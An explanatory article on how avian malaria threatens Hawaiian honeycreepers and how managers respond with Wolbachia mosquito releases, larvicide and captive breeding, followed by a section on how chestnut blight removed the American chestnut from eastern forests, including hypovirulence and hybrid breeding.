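Under these assumptions, a mosquito that feeds on an infected bird at the warmer temperature is more than three times as likely to survive until it is probably infectious, and it reaches that point ten days sooner. The real gap may be smaller if mosquitoes live longer in the cold, but cold also limits their breeding, which continues all year in the lowlands.

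Because of these effects, malaria transmission varies with elevation. *Modeling Future Conservation of Hawaiian Honeycreepers by Mosquito Management and Translocation* describes constant transmission in warm, low forests, seasonal epidemics at middle elevations and little transmission higher up.

Warming moves these bands uphill. Air cools by roughly 6 °C for every 1,000 metres of altitude, so one degree of warming shifts a given temperature about 170 metres up the mountain. Kauaʻi's birds can move no higher than the island's summit, at 1,598 metres. Warmth makes malaria more dangerous to honeycreepers, whereas it probably protects some frogs from chytrid fungus.

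Birds have more room to escape malaria on the island of Hawaiʻi, where forest grows much higher. *Hakalau's moving castle* (Hunt, Kendall and colleagues, 2026) linked changes in bird numbers below 1,700 metres at the Hakalau refuge to longer warm seasons and shrinking disease-free habitat. Above 1,900 metres, nearly all species increased, probably because replanted forest gave them new disease-free habitat. Planting trees can therefore make up for some of the loss, but only on mountains that still have cold land to plant.

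Malaria also harms some honeycreeper species much more than others. *Mitigating Future Avian Malaria Threats to Hawaiian Forest Birds from Climate Change* modelled populations at middle and high elevations and predicted that ʻapapane would decline by less than 20% even under the worst climate projection. The ʻiʻiwi was far more sensitive. A death rate above 60% in the laboratory therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a species will collapse, because the outcome also depends on how many birds become infected and how quickly survivors breed.

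### Nearly every bird can infect mosquitoes

The 2026 study tested the common view that native birds are the main source of infection by analysing 4,218 blood samples from 34 native and introduced species, caught at 78 forest sites on four islands. The parasite was present in 1,275 samples, from 28 species. Malaria was found at 63 of the 64 sites where more than eight birds were tested.

The team then used the canary experiments to estimate how often each wild bird would infect a mosquito. The number of parasites in a bird's blood had surprisingly little effect. At 24 °C, a 100,000-fold increase in parasites raised the chance that a mosquito had a widespread infection after ten days from 18% to about 44%. Native birds carried eight times as many parasites as introduced birds on average, but would infect an estimated 24% of mosquitoes, compared with 20% for introduced birds.

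Light, long-lasting infections therefore cause most of the transmission. A Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi with a heavy early infection is about 1.8 times as infectious to mosquitoes as one with a light infection, but the light stage lasts about 25 times as long. Over a surviving bird's life, the light stage should infect

25.3 / 1.83 ≈ 14 times as many mosquitoes.

For ʻapapane the ratio is about nine. These ratios leave out birds that die during the early stage. If 65% of ʻamakihi die at that stage, their ratio falls from 14 to about five per infected bird (0.35 × 14), so most infected mosquitoes would still have picked up the parasite from birds with light infections.

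Transmission also depends on how often mosquitoes bite each species. The team combined its estimates with bird counts from 11 sites on the island of Hawaiʻi. House finches, an introduced species, made up 3% of the birds where they occurred but accounted for about 30% of the estimated transmission there, apparently because mosquitoes bite them often. Warbling white-eyes made up 34% of birds across the sites but accounted for 9% of estimated transmission. At several sites with few finches, native ʻapapane and ʻamakihi were the main sources of transmission.

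Given these results, it is more useful to treat the whole bird community as the reservoir than to look for one reservoir host. Both native and introduced birds contribute to transmission, so the disease may not slow when one vulnerable species declines.

Removing a single carrier species would probably not help much either. In the study's formula, R0 is the square root of the species' combined contributions, because the parasite has to pass through both a bird and a mosquito. If house finches supply 30% of the total and everything else stays the same, removing them would lower R0 by only

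1 − √0.7 = 16%.

Mosquitoes might also switch to biting other birds. This is a strong argument for controlling mosquitoes, because the parasite needs them to spread from any infected bird.

The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The researchers used canaries as substitutes for wild birds, and they inferred biting rates from how often each species was infected instead of identifying the blood inside mosquitoes. This method would underestimate how often mosquitoes bite a species that catches malaria less easily or clears it sooner. The researchers also tested for parasites that had spread through the mosquito's body, not for parasites in its saliva. But malaria at almost every site is direct evidence that many different bird communities can sustain it.

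### The collapse of the ʻakikiki

The ʻakikiki is the best evidence that malaria can eliminate a wild honeycreeper population, because biologists were following the birds while the disease spread into their refuge. Justin Hite, Lisa Crampton and Eben Paxton analysed monitoring data from 2015 to 2022 at Halepaʻakai, in Kauaʻi's high Alakaʻi Wilderness Preserve. According to Maui Now, malaria infections increased, adult survival fell sharply and the number of breeding pairs declined, while nesting success stayed relatively stable.

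Steady nesting success helps narrow down the cause. Rats take eggs and chicks and sometimes kill nesting females, so a surge in rats should have reduced nesting success. A rise in adult deaths, however, can wipe out a population that is still nesting successfully. In an invented example, if adult survival in a stable population fell from 80% to 50% a year while breeding stayed the same, the population would shrink by 30% a year, and 100 birds would become 17 within five years.

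An expert assessment reported by Big Island Now estimated that 45 ʻakikiki remained in the wild and that their range had shrunk by 68%. By July 2023 only five were left, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023). The last known wild bird, a female called Pakele, was probably born in 2019 and was last seen in August 2025. She made 13 nesting attempts, more than any other known ʻakikiki, and lost two mates (Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project, *Honoring Pakele, the last known wild ʻakikiki*, 2026).

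Pakele, an ʻakikiki, may have had malaria while successfully raising young, according to Hawaiʻi DLNR's *Paying Homage to the Last ‘Akikiki in the Wild* (2024). If so, at least one ʻakikiki could tolerate the parasite, but by then too few others remained for that tolerance to spread through the population.

Competition for food could also reduce adult survival without affecting nests much. Freed and Cann (2013), in *Females Lead Population Collapse of the Endangered Hawaii Creeper*, attributed the low survival of breeding females in a similar honeycreeper at Hakalau to competition with introduced white-eyes. White-eyes have also increased exponentially on Kauaʻi, according to Hunt, Crampton and colleagues (2025), in *Disease-driven collapse of the native Kauaʻi avifauna*. Hungry birds might cope less well with malaria, so the two causes could have acted together.

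Malaria is still the better explanation for most of the decline. Infections rose as adult survival fell, and a single infected bite kills most birds in several related species. Other Kauaʻi honeycreepers have also crashed as mosquitoes moved uphill. The expert assessment had estimated that 638 ʻakekeʻe remained in the wild, but only a few were left in October 2026. *Native birds suffer dramatic decline on Kauaʻi* (Bender, 2026) reports that Kauaʻi ʻamakihi and ʻanianiau are thought to have fallen from thousands in 2023 to hundreds. Competition that built up over decades is unlikely to have reduced so many species this quickly.

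The case would be stronger if researchers could compare the survival of infected and uninfected ʻakikiki, or examine more of the wild birds that died. Such evidence is hard to collect because a small bird that dies in dense forest usually rots or is eaten before anyone finds it. From the monitoring, researchers can conclude that malaria is very likely the main cause, but they cannot determine the exact share of deaths it caused.

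Captive breeding, which began in 2015, has kept the ʻakikiki from complete extinction. Thirty-one were in human care in September 2026, according to Maui Now's *Avian malaria linked to loss of ʻakikiki in wild, new research says* (2026). Unexplained deaths among captive birds earlier that year show how vulnerable such a small group is even without malaria. Maui Now's *Sudden and unexplained illness in honeycreepers reported at Maui Bird Conservation Center* (2026) reports that initial tests also ruled out bird flu.

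Malaria does not explain every recent honeycreeper decline. The palila lives high on the slopes of Mauna Kea, where malaria is rare, yet its numbers fell by 89% between 1998 and 2021. Hunt, Asing and colleagues (2025), in *The continued decline of the Palila (Loxioides bailleui) on Mauna Kea*, conclude that people are not removing long-known threats to the bird fast enough. They also warn that drought and fire could endanger the small remaining population.

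### Signs of evolved resistance

Some ʻamakihi populations have become much better at surviving malaria. On the island of Hawaiʻi, ʻamakihi from low elevations, where malaria is common, survive experimental infections far more often than those from high forests. Neddermeyer and colleagues also cite an unpublished experiment in which all the infected birds of a closely related species, the Oʻahu ʻamakihi, survived. Oʻahu has no malaria-free refuge, so this species has faced the parasite across its whole range.

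Neddermeyer and colleagues looked for genes that help Oʻahu ʻamakihi resist malaria by comparing the genomes of 35 wild birds, 13 with malaria parasites in their blood and 22 without. They identified nearly 600 small DNA differences associated with infection. Several were in or near genes that control calcium inside cells, which the parasite needs to multiply. The birds might therefore resist malaria by limiting what the parasite can use, as well as through their immune systems.

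The individual genes are very uncertain. In the main analysis, the team tested 426,241 positions in the genome with a threshold so strict that chance alone should produce about 0.05 false results:

426,241 × 0.000000117 ≈ 0.05.

Yet 36,541 positions passed. Malaria resistance is unlikely to involve that many independent positions, and the researchers thought many were false positives. The most genetically distinct groups of birds also had some of the largest differences in infection rate, so ordinary genetic differences between those groups could be mistaken for malaria resistance genes. The team therefore concentrated on the 425 strongest results from that analysis, but these could have the same problem.

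A bird with a clear blood test may not be resistant, because parasites can remain in other tissues or at levels too low to detect. Earlier studies of Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi also found signs that calcium regulation is involved, though they identified different genes, which gives the idea some support. For now, the evidence from infection experiments that ʻamakihi have evolved a defence is much stronger than the evidence from the genome study about how it works.

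Other honeycreepers may not have time to evolve in the same way. ʻAmakihi had large populations across a wide range of elevations, so many birds were exposed to the parasite and some survived to breed. The ʻakikiki had retreated to high forests with little malaria, which protected it for decades but also made resistance less likely to evolve. By the time mosquitoes reached those forests, the ʻakikiki population was already small.

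## Can releasing Wolbachia-carrying mosquitoes save the honeycreepers?

Releasing these mosquitoes might save the honeycreepers, but early evidence from Hawaii shows no benefit to the birds so far. The method, called the incompatible insect technique, uses male mosquitoes whose *Wolbachia* bacteria stop the eggs of wild females from hatching. It has worked well against other mosquitoes in other countries. Birds, Not Mosquitoes, the partnership that brought it to Maui and Kauaʻi, has paused the releases.

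### Why the eggs fail

*Wolbachia* lives inside the cells of more than half of all insect species. Mothers pass it on in their eggs. Fathers do not pass it on, but a male's bacteria still affect his young:

1. While his sperm develop, the bacteria make proteins that alter them. The finished sperm contain no bacteria but keep the alteration.
2. The sperm fertilises an egg in the usual way.
3. If the female carries a matching strain, the bacteria in her egg supply a protein that counteracts the alteration, and the embryo develops.
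4. If she lacks that strain, the father's chromosomes fail to separate properly when the embryo first divides, and it dies.

Biologists identified the bacterial genes responsible in 2017, according to The Wolbachia Project's *Protecting Hawaiʻi's Native Birds Through Wolbachia* (2026).

Hawaii's southern house mosquitoes already carry one strain of Wolbachia. Birds, Not Mosquitoes' *Incompatible Insect Technique (IIT)* explains that researchers collected eggs in Hawaii, gave the mosquitoes an incompatible strain in a mainland laboratory and bred them in large numbers. The new strain also occurs in the Asian tiger mosquito, which is common in Hawaii. The method does not alter the genes of the mosquito or the bacterium. The partnership set out to release only males, because males do not bite.

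### How many males it takes

Crews on Maui aimed for about ten released males per wild male, according to Doucette (2026), in *Holding the Mosquito Line*. Laboratory males often compete poorly for mates, so suppose each is half as successful as a wild one. Ten released males then count as five, and the share of matings that produce young is

1 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) = 1/6.

If the population would otherwise grow fivefold in a generation, it now changes by a factor of

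5 × 1/6 = 0.83,

so it shrinks by about 17%. The decline then speeds up if crews keep releasing the same number, because wild males become rarer and the ratio improves. The next generation would face 12 released males per wild one, and after five generations the population would be below 1% of its original size.

A small change in the assumptions reverses the result. If released males are only a third as successful at mating as wild ones, the population grows by 15% in the first generation. Real mosquitoes may also breed faster as they become scarcer, because larvae survive better in uncrowded pools. The formula also leaves out females that mate elsewhere and then fly in, and releasing more males can't make those females infertile.

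### The releases and the pause

Releases began on Maui in November 2023, over about 3,000 acres of mid-elevation forest. Twice a week, helicopters dropped paper-pulp pods that each held about a thousand male mosquitoes. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Conservationists hope millions of mosquitoes will help save Hawaiʻi's native birds* (2024) puts the total at 500,000 a week, and Doucette reports more than 25 million in the first year.

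That is roughly 170 males per acre per week. Released males live for only about a week, so they could continue to outnumber wild males ten to one only where there were fewer than about 17 wild males per acre.

Releases on Kauaʻi followed in February 2025, with helicopters covering 3,000 acres of the Alakaʻi Plateau, according to the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Newsletter* (2026). Crews also began using drones in 2025, so releases could continue when no helicopter was available. Every male mosquito came from the mainland in weekly shipments, which delays could disrupt, and Doucette writes that this system could not have supported expansion across the state.

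The partnership received more than $49 million in federal money and $2.4 million from the state, according to *In the War On Mosquitos, Bird Advocates Shift Their Game Plan* (Greenaway, 2026). Chris Farmer of the American Bird Conservancy, one of the partners, told Greenaway that the project was "a big swing". The Wolbachia Project noted on 1 December 2026 that the partnership had paused its use of the technique in Hawaii.

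### Early results on Maui

The Maui team monitored adult mosquitoes in traps, larvae in pools, and egg rafts, which are floating clusters of eggs. The rafts are the most direct test, and in the example above about five in six should fail to hatch. If most rafts in treated forest hatch normally, either the released males are not finding mates or many females mated before entering the area.

Trap counts are harder to interpret because mosquitoes are already scarce in these forests. Maui Forest Bird Recovery Project's *Newsletter 2025* (2025) reports that in some months the traps caught no mosquitoes in either treated areas or very similar untreated ones. The pattern could also differ the following year. Doucette describes fewer wild females in the traps but gives no numbers, so this is only a hint of success.

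In a master's thesis, *Listening to Hope*, Smith (2025) looked for an effect on the birds themselves. Smith ran 54 sound recorders in treated forest and in an untreated area to the west through the 2024 and 2025 breeding seasons. Smith then used software to search the recordings for six honeycreeper species, checked samples by ear, and estimated how often each species called.

If the releases were helping, calls should have increased more in the treated forest than in the untreated one, but this did not happen for any species. ʻIʻiwi calls rose by 85% in the untreated area and did not rise significantly in the treated one. ʻApapane calls rose by 33% in the untreated area and 17% in the treated one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

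Smith reasonably concluded that the birds had not had enough time to respond. The ʻākohekohe, a crested honeycreeper found only on Maui, might need five to ten years to show an increase, and the kiwikiu, or Maui parrotbill, ten. The comparison was also imperfect because the untreated forest was lower and was poorer habitat for ʻiʻiwi, and neither the ʻākohekohe nor the kiwikiu lived there. The thesis therefore neither shows that the technique failed nor supports the claim that it was working.

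### Results in other countries

On two islands in China, the technique reduced dengue-carrying mosquitoes by 90%, according to Scientific American. In an Australian trial, crews released males three times a week for 20 weeks, at starting ratios between five and ten to one, and mosquito numbers fell by well over 80% compared with untreated areas. In Singapore, releases prevented an estimated 2,351 dengue cases across eight areas, though Charles (2026) warns in *Singapore fought dengue by releasing more mosquitoes* that the figure has caveats. The Singapore result is the most relevant to the birds because it concerns disease as well as mosquito numbers.

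All three programmes targeted *Aedes* mosquitoes, a different genus from Hawaii's *Culex*. But the same kind of incompatibility can work in Hawaii's species, the southern house mosquito. In 1967 the biologist Hannes Laven reported using it to eradicate that species from a village in Burma. The harder problem is probably the terrain. A crew in a town can release mosquitoes from the street, whereas the Hawaiian forests are steep, often covered in cloud and full of small breeding sites such as bogs and hollows in tree ferns.

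### Females released by mistake

Opponents focus on the risk that some females slip through sorting. Hawai‘i Unites' *Just Three Bacteria-Infected Female Mosquitoes Released Can Cause Population Replacement* argues that a handful could establish the laboratory strain in the wild. The group's language is alarmist, but the mechanism is real. A laboratory female is fertile with released males, which outnumber the wild ones. In the example above, five in six of her possible matings would be fertile, compared with one in six for a wild female. Her strain would multiply about fourfold per generation while the wild strain shrank. Once her strain became common, the released males would no longer stop eggs from hatching.

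Birds, Not Mosquitoes replies that it sorts the insects twice. A sieve holds back female pupae, which are larger, and a camera system then checks the adults' antennae and abdomens. Even with an error rate of one in a million, 25 million insects would include about 25 females. Many would die without breeding, so the new Wolbachia strain wouldn't necessarily take over the wild population, but crews would need to test wild mosquitoes for it regularly.

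Replacement would probably not make malaria worse, because Kilpatrick, Seidl and colleagues found in 2024 that the new strain does not change the mosquito's ability to transmit Hawaii's avian malaria. The main danger is that the technique would stop working. The Chinese programme reduced this danger by also irradiating its mosquitoes, which sterilises any females released by accident.

Hawai‘i Unites also sued, claiming that the state's environmental assessment for Maui was inadequate. An appeals court ruled for the state in April 2025, according to NY1's *Appeals court sides with state on mosquito release* (2025). Hawai‘i Unites' *State Supreme Court Ends our Mosquito Case* reports that the state Supreme Court later declined to take the case. The rulings concerned the assessment, so they are not evidence about whether the releases help birds.

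### No end date

A more serious practical objection is that releases would have to continue indefinitely, as Doucette accepts. Crews cannot treat a whole island, so fertile mosquitoes keep flying in from untreated land. Mosquitoes can return quickly once releases stop. In the Australian trial, the population in one of the three treated areas had recovered completely by the season after the releases. Another area still had reduced numbers, and the third had no adult mosquitoes early in that season.

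Other kinds of mosquito control also have to be kept up. Crampton, of the Kauaʻi project, compared mosquito control to a brake on a train in Hawaiʻi DLNR's *Aerial War Against Bird-Killing Mosquitoes on Kaua‘i and Maui* (2024): "So, we have to keep applying that brake." An endless programme may still be worth paying for if the alternative is extinction. But it has to continue through every budget cut and supply failure, because a species with a few dozen birds left may not survive one bad year.

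### Killing the larvae

The main alternative in the field is Bti, a bacterium whose toxins kill mosquito larvae. Helicopters spray it over the forest so that droplets fall into the pools where mosquitoes breed. Bti suits places with many mosquitoes because it does not depend on outnumbering wild males.

*Aerial Biolarvicide Applications to Protect Hawaiian Forest Birds from Invasive Mosquitoes* (Berthold, Webber and colleagues, 2025) describes trials on both islands in 2023 and early 2024 of a spray combining Bti with a related bacterium. The team left plastic cups on the forest floor during spraying, then took them to a laboratory and added ten larvae to each. Far more larvae died in cups from sprayed areas, including some that had been under vegetation. The spray therefore reaches at least some of the pools.

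The evidence that spraying reduces adult mosquitoes is weaker. Traps on Kauaʻi caught only 41 mosquitoes in 307 trap nights. Berthold and colleagues report fewer mosquitoes in the sprayed area than in the comparison area, but caution that differences in terrain probably affected the catch. Numbers returned to their earlier level once spraying stopped.

Each session cost about $20,000 for 145 hectares, or $138 per hectare. By the end of 2025 the Kauaʻi team was treating 2,000 acres, about 810 hectares. Spraying that area every two weeks all year at the trial price would cost

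810 × $138 × 26 ≈ $2.9 million a year.

The actual cost is probably lower, because crews have since stopped using the second bacterium and started using less water. They also may not need to spray all year.

### Captive flocks

Captive breeding can preserve species that may die out in the wild before mosquito control can save them. Besides its work with the ʻakikiki, the Kauaʻi team has begun building a captive flock of ʻanianiau, a small yellow honeycreeper whose wild population fell from about 8,700 in 2018 to 3,500 in 2023. Only two were in captivity before 2024. The team brought in 11 more that year and collected eggs in 2025, which raised the total to 12 males and 6 females.

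This is still a small base for a species. Geneticists estimate the effective size of a flock with unequal numbers of each sex as

4 × males × females / (males + females) = 4 × 12 × 6 / 18 = 16.

A flock of that effective size loses about 3% of its genetic variation per generation, even if every bird breeds. The Kauaʻi team planned to collect more eggs in 2026, which would help. Because the team started while thousands of ʻanianiau remained, it can still choose birds from different places and families, which is no longer possible for the ʻakikiki.

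Captive birds also need a safe place to be released. In 2019, biologists moved kiwikiu to Nakula, a reserve on the drier side of Maui's Haleakalā volcano that they had spent six years fencing and replanting. Within weeks the birds fell severely ill or disappeared, and post-mortems confirmed malaria. Nakula had far more mosquitoes than the team expected at that elevation, and the restored habitat was of little use without mosquito control.

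### Higher islands

Kauaʻi's birds would have to leave the island to reach colder forest. Schneck (2026), in *Some Hawaiian Birds Face Extinction as Mosquitoes Spread Avian Malaria*, raises the possibility of moving them to islands with higher forests. The best candidate is probably the island of Hawaiʻi, where honeycreepers have been increasing above 1,900 metres at the Hakalau refuge. Forest at that height is about 300 metres above Kauaʻi's summit and should be nearly 2 °C cooler, enough to slow the parasite considerably.

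Biologists call such a move a conservation introduction, because it takes a species outside its normal range. The introduced birds could compete or interbreed with local birds, bring diseases, or fail to find the right food. Maui Now's *New conservation framework helps guide critical decisions for Maui forest birds* (October 2026) reported on a guide to help managers weigh these decisions.

Hawaii has some recent experience with moving a bird species between islands. The ʻalalā, a crow, was last seen in the wild on the island of Hawaiʻi in 2002. Biologists had trouble returning it there, so in late 2024 they released five captive-reared birds on Maui. All five were doing well after six months. But crows are larger than honeycreepers and easier to track, and the biologists were still giving these birds extra food.

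For a species down to its last few dozen birds, moving is probably less risky than staying on Kauaʻi. The case for moving the ʻanianiau is weaker because it probably still has hundreds of wild birds and might benefit from mosquito control where it is.

### Genetic methods

Genetic engineering might eventually remove the need to keep releasing mosquitoes indefinitely. A gene drive is a genetic change that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a population from a fairly small release. A drive that reduced fertility could suppress mosquitoes across a whole island, including places helicopters don't reach. It would also be much harder to reverse than weekly releases of males that soon die, and it could spread to places where nobody had agreed to it. Other genetic methods are self-limiting, so they would still need repeated releases. An earlier Birds, Not Mosquitoes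 information page described genetic tools as a possibility the project was not then exploring. These tools are unlikely to be ready in time to help the rarest honeycreepers.

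## How did blight remove the American chestnut from its forests without killing every tree?

Chestnut blight kills the trunk of an American chestnut (*Castanea dentata*) but not its roots. The roots send up new shoots, and the fungus usually kills these before they can produce nuts. Unlike the rarest honeycreepers, the chestnut still numbers in the hundreds of millions, yet it has almost disappeared from the forest canopy.

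### How common the tree was

An article from Harvard's Arnold Arboretum shows that chestnut once made up less than a quarter of the eastern forest as a whole, although writers often claim that share. Early land surveyors marked boundaries with trees and often noted the species. In nine northeastern states, only 3% of these trees were chestnuts, while 22% were beeches. The chestnut's range covered about 309,000 square miles, a third of the eastern forest.

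The American chestnut was far more common in some places than in others. On one mountain in western Virginia, it made up more than half of the canopy. Logging helped it spread, because chestnut stumps resprout more vigorously than those of other hardwoods. By the early twentieth century, it made up an estimated half of the standing timber in Connecticut.

People used the strong, rot-resistant wood for buildings and fences, and ate the nuts or fed them to livestock. In *King Chestnut?*, Davis (2021) adds that the wood helped build the country's nineteenth-century transport and communication networks.

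The usual estimate is that blight killed three to four billion trees. Dalgleish, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Consequences of Shifts in Abundance and Distribution of American Chestnut*, cite a figure of 4.2 billion for the population before the blight, but note that it may or may not include seedlings. Spread over the whole range, that would be

4.2 billion / (309,000 × 640 acres) ≈ 21 trees per acre,

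including farmland and towns. This is believable if the figure includes saplings, but it seems high if it counts only full-grown trees. Blight probably did kill billions of stems, but the number of large trees is much less certain.

### From the Bronx to Alabama

The fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, comes from East Asia, where it does little harm to Chinese chestnuts. It probably reached the United States on chestnut trees imported from Japan. Staff at the Bronx Zoo in New York noticed dying chestnuts in 1904, but evidence suggests that trees on Long Island were already infected by 1893.

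By 1906 the fungus was in New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. It advanced roughly 19 miles (30 kilometres) a year, according to Roanoke College's *Research explains larger-than-life perceptions of American chestnut*. Bd moved through Central America at a similar speed.

Pennsylvania made the most determined attempt to stop the blight. In 1911 the state set up a commission to find and cut down infected trees ahead of the main front, but it closed two years later. By 1915 all government containment efforts had ended, and by the early 1940s the fungus had destroyed the chestnut canopy throughout the tree's range.

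Felling trees had little chance of stopping the blight. Wind and animals carry the spores, and the fungus also lives on other tree species, as Don't Move Firewood's *Chestnut Blight* explains. Crews would have had to find every new infection while it was still small. People also moved the fungus much further than the wind did. In 1912 it turned up in British Columbia, in a planting of chestnuts ordered from American nurseries.

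### How a canker kills a trunk

Spores enter through cracks and wounds in the bark. The fungus releases oxalic acid, which kills the tree's cells, and then feeds on the dead tissue. This produces a canker, a sunken or swollen patch of dying bark. The cambium, the thin layer of dividing cells that forms new wood and bark, lies underneath. Once a canker has girdled the trunk, meaning it has killed the cambium all the way around, everything above it dies.

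In a field experiment described by Prospero, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) in *Testing the efficiency of natural hypovirulence for biological control of chestnut blight*, cankers on European chestnut sprouts grew by an average of 16 centimetres a year. A single canker widening at that rate would encircle a stem 10 centimetres thick in about two years and a trunk 60 centimetres thick in nearly 12. But the blight often killed mature American chestnuts within two or three years. They probably had many cankers at once, and the fungus may also have grown faster in their less resistant bark.

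Soil protects the roots from the fungus, so the cycle of sprouting and dying back can continue for decades.

Another introduced pathogen shows how much the roots matter. *Phytophthora cinnamomi*, which causes root rot, spread through the South between about 1825 and 1875 and may have permanently eliminated chestnut from parts of the southern lowlands before blight arrived.

### A living tree without its former role

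Dalgleish and colleagues used the US Forest Service's national forest inventory to estimate how much chestnut was left. Field crews visit permanent plots, about one for every 2,400 hectares, and count trees and seedlings in small circles within each plot. Using data from 2002 to 2012, Dalgleish and colleagues estimated that there were 431 million living chestnut stems, give or take 30 million. About 360 million of these, or 84%, were less than 2.5 centimetres thick at chest height.

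The total is about 10% of 4.2 billion, but this percentage overstates how well the tree has survived. If the old estimate left out seedlings, it should be compared with only the 71 million larger stems, which are 1.7% of 4.2 billion. Even that comparison involves treating thin saplings as equal to canopy trees, although a trunk 50 centimetres thick has (50/2)² = 625 times the cross-section of a 2-centimetre sprout.

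Davis questions whether the chestnut is functionally extinct, because millions of trees still flower and a few produce viable nuts. That is good evidence against treating the species as doomed. But scattered flowering sprouts don't feed wildlife or shade the ground as the old trees did, so the chestnut is still functionally extinct in the ecologists' sense.

The lack of seed also makes it harder for the chestnut to evolve resistance. ʻAmakihi that survived malaria raised young, so genes that helped them survive could spread, but a chestnut that resprouts is genetically the same tree as before and just as susceptible to blight. It also can't fertilise itself, so even a sprout that lives long enough to flower needs another flowering chestnut nearby to produce seed.

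Other hosts keep the fungus in the forest. Don't Move Firewood lists several oaks, maple, hickory, American beech, tulip poplar and chinquapins, which are smaller relatives of the chestnut. The infection causes mild symptoms in oaks and maples but does not kill them, according to *Filling the Gap in Southern Europe*. These trees act as a reservoir, like the tolerant frogs that carry Bd, although nobody has shown how much of the infection in chestnuts comes from them. Chestnut sprouts also give the fungus a steady supply of susceptible bark, so it is unlikely to run out of hosts.

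### What changed in the forest

Oaks took over much of the canopy, along with red maple, hickory and tulip poplar. Oaks also produce nuts, so they replaced some of the lost food. Davis cites an estimate that total nut production still fell by as much as 34% where chestnuts had been nearly half of the nut-bearing trees. A later study suggests the loss was larger, because chestnuts may have supplied up to 80% of the nuts and acorns in some years.

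The effect on animals is harder to measure because nobody was systematically counting them at the time. Computer models predict declines in deer, squirrels, chipmunks and mice. Older residents of the Great Smoky Mountains also remembered such losses, and one of them, Walter Cole, recalled in the 1960s that squirrels had fallen to less than a tenth of their former number. But people were also hunting and logging heavily in those decades, so we can't tell from these memories how much of the loss was due to blight. The Allegheny woodrat is a stronger case, since it stored hundreds of chestnuts for the winter and is now endangered. Davis also mentions a claim that hawks, cougars and bobcats declined as their prey did, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

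The loss affected streams too. In a 1988 experiment, young stoneflies grew faster and became larger adults on decaying chestnut leaves than on oak leaves. Fallen chestnut logs rot so slowly that they still made up 24% of the woody debris in one Appalachian stream more than 60 years after the blight.

Some insects may have died out with the mature trees. In 1978 Paul Opler of the US Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that the blight had driven seven moth species extinct. Biologists have since found two of them alive, the chestnut clearwing and the confederate microbagworm. The entomologist David Wagner counted 41 modern invertebrate extinctions in North America and linked five of them to the loss of the chestnut.

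The evidence for these five extinctions is weak, because it is mainly an absence of records and few people search for small, obscure moths. Two of the seven moths have been rediscovered, or 29%, close to the share of missing harlequin frogs that have been found again. Moths whose caterpillars eat chestnut leaves would still have had hundreds of millions of sprouts to feed on. A species that needed old bark or a regular supply of flowers or nuts is more likely to have died out. Any of the five that are extinct would be indirect victims of the blight, like the eelgrass limpet.

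### A virus that weakens the fungus

Blight also reached Europe, where biologists first officially detected it in 1938. The European chestnut is susceptible, and the disease was severe for two decades. Then cankers on some Italian trees began to heal. MacDonald and Double (2005), in *Hypovirulence*, describe how the French mycologist Jean Grente took unusually pale strains of the fungus from these cankers. The pale strains rarely killed healthy chestnuts and could pass their weakness on to deadly strains. A virus that infects the fungus, CHV1, causes this weakness, which biologists call hypovirulence.

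The virus CHV1 cannot survive outside the fungus. It enters some of the fungus's spores, which can carry it to another canker. There the spore grows into threads. If these fuse with the threads of the strain already present, the virus spreads to that strain.

Many strains can't fuse, however. At least six genes control compatibility, each with two versions, and two strains are fully compatible only if they match at all of them. Six such genes allow 2⁶ = 64 types. MacDonald and Double compare how many types researchers found in different places:

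| Place | Fungus samples tested | Compatibility types found |
|---|---|---|
| Finzel, Maryland | 57 | 25 |
| Bartow, West Virginia | 61 | 29 |
| Italy | 716 | 20 |
| China | 79 | 71 |
| Japan | 30 | 29 |

The contrast with Italy is even stronger than it looks, because a larger sample should turn up more types. If the 29 types in West Virginia were equally common, two strains chosen at random would match only about 3% of the time. At Kašt, one of the Croatian sites that Prospero and colleagues studied, two types made up 66% of the fungus population. Two random strains there would match at least

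0.42² + 0.24² = 23% of the time.

Prospero and colleagues tested how well the virus CHV1 spreads in European forests. In 2014 they infected healthy sprouts with virus-free fungus at six sites in Switzerland, Croatia and North Macedonia where the virus was already established. After 26 months, 32% to 88% of the cankers had picked up the virus, depending on the site. About 40% of the cankers with the virus had stopped expanding, compared with 9% of those without it. The virus slowed canker growth in Switzerland and North Macedonia, but not measurably in Croatia.

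The virus also crossed between different compatibility types more often than laboratory tests had predicted. The two North Macedonian sites had only one type each, yet they had the lowest and highest shares of virus-infected cankers in the experiment. So compatibility can't be the only thing that controls how well the virus spreads. The site with the lowest share also had the least virus at the start, which may explain why the virus spread slowly there.

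Attempts to control chestnut blight with the virus in eastern North America have almost all failed, according to Milgroom and Cortesi's *Biological control of chestnut blight with hypovirulence* (2004). Treating a canker by hand often works, but a sprout usually develops many more cankers, and the virus seldom reaches them unaided.

The most informative American trial took place at West Salem, Wisconsin, in a planted stand outside the tree's natural range. All the fungus there belonged to a single clone, so incompatibility between strains was not an obstacle to the viruses. Between 1992 and 1997, researchers put viruses into about 650 cankers on 138 trees. By 1999, 71% of samples from new, untreated cankers on the treated trees showed signs of viral infection. On untreated trees, the figure was 28%, and it fell to 9% the next year. The viruses spread within trees but much less readily between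 them.

The European chestnut's slightly greater resistance probably also helps, because a tree that dies more slowly gives the virus more time to arrive. Many European chestnuts also grow in orchards or managed woods with few competing species. Most American chestnuts are shaded sprouts scattered among other trees, and these sprouts die before they develop many cankers for the virus to infect. Some planted stands in Michigan have recovered with a different virus, and they also have little competition and few compatibility types of the fungus.

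The virus is also subject to a trade-off between virulence and spread. A strain that severely weakens the fungus protects the tree best, but the fungus then produces few spores to carry the virus elsewhere. MacDonald and Double suggest that a milder virus might give better control across a forest, even if it heals each canker less completely.

### Breeding with Chinese chestnuts

The oldest approach to restoring the tree is to cross it with Chinese chestnuts, which resist blight. The first hybrids are half Chinese. To recover the tall American form, breeders repeatedly cross them with American chestnuts and keep the most resistant offspring. Each of these backcrosses halves the Chinese share, so after three the trees are about 94% American on average.

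Backcrossing works well if resistance depends on a few genes. A hybrid passes on each of its Chinese resistance genes to half of its offspring. If there are two such genes, inherited separately, a quarter of the seedlings inherit both. If there are ten, only one seedling in 1,024 inherits them all. Progress has been slow because resistance has a complex genetic basis, according to *Genomic approaches to accelerate American chestnut restoration* (2026). Repeated backcrossing removes much of the resistance along with the unwanted Chinese traits.

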